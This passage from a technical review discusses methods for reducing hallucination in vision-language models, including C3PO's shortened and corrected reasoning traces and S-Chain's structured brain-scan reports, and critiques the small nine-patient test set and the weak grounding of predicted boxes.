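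It is also unclear how much the reflection reward contributed. Most of the gain on MathVerse came during reinforcement learning, but that stage also rewarded correct answers. Comparison with a matched model trained without the reflection reward, like the one Tian and colleagues trained for VAPO, would separate the two effects.

### Training on shorter and corrected traces

Fang and colleagues focused on the trace because they found that when it contained no invented content, the answer almost never did either. Their method, C3PO, has two stages. They first shorten the model's own traces by removing the 10% of tokens that carry the least information, and train the model on the shortened versions.

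They then have a stronger open-weight model correct invented details. They train the original model to prefer the corrected trace to three worse ones: its own uncorrected trace, a trace written with parts of the picture hidden, and a trace written under instructions to rely on expectations. They report fewer hallucinations in five models, all with 7 billion parameters.

The shortening stage reduced hallucinations even without the corrections, but the main reason is unlikely to be that shorter traces draw less attention away from the image. If a model attended equally to every token, with 1,000 image tokens and 100 prompt tokens, cutting a trace from 290 tokens to 261 would raise the image's share of attention at the end of the trace from 72% to only 73%. The additional training may have made the model's reasoning more careful for some other reason.

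### Tying each step to part of the image

Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, trained models to follow a fixed procedure, much like a radiologist's structured report. For each slice of a brain scan, the model had to:

1. mark the relevant region by writing the coordinates of a box
2. describe any abnormality there
3. grade it on standard clinical scales
4. classify the patient as having no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia

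Three doctors spent about 2,100 hours preparing the examples for roughly 12,000 images. The table compares models that learned all four steps with models that learned only to give the final classification.

| Model | Final answer only | All four steps | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (medical) | 45.9% | 59.4% | 13.5 |
| ExGra-Med (medical) | 49.4% | 60.4% | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 46.8% | 55.7% | 8.9 |
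| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% | 4.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% | 2.9 |

The gains are less certain than they seem, because the 1,542 test images come from only nine patients. An average patient accounts for 171 images, or 11% of the test. Going from wrong to right on every image from one such patient would therefore give ExGra-Med about the same 11-point gain. All five models improved, which is encouraging, but they were all tested on the same nine patients.

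These are small open models too. Le-Duc and colleagues also tested four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o3, giving each up to 16 examples per diagnosis. They did worse than the small models that had the full training, but they had seen far fewer examples.

The structure doesn't guarantee grounding. ExGra-Med's boxes overlapped the doctors' by an average of only 25% of the two boxes' combined area. Supplying the correct boxes raised its diagnostic accuracy by only about two points, so the later steps seem to have made little use of the coordinates. When the researchers also supplied the correct descriptions, accuracy rose to 99%. A correct description nearly determines the diagnosis, so the hard part is producing that description from the scan.

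Medical models trained on traces that GPT-4.1 had written in the same format were only four to five points less accurate than those trained on the doctors' traces, and still more accurate than those trained on the final answer alone. Yet GPT-4.1's traces often had missing or misplaced boxes, and after training on them, ExGra-Med's own boxes overlapped with the doctors' by only 4%. This also suggests that much of the benefit may come from practice at describing and grading abnormalities, not from linking them to the right place.

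Requiring a model to fill in entries can also encourage it to make things up, as requiring a minimum number of points did in Goel and colleagues' chart test. A template for scans should therefore let the model write that a region is normal or that the image doesn't show it.

ExGra-Med was more accurate when the researchers highlighted the correct regions on the scan (73%) than when they gave their coordinates in text (62%). Like the boxes and descriptions that helped models on other medical images, both methods require someone to know where to look before the model starts.
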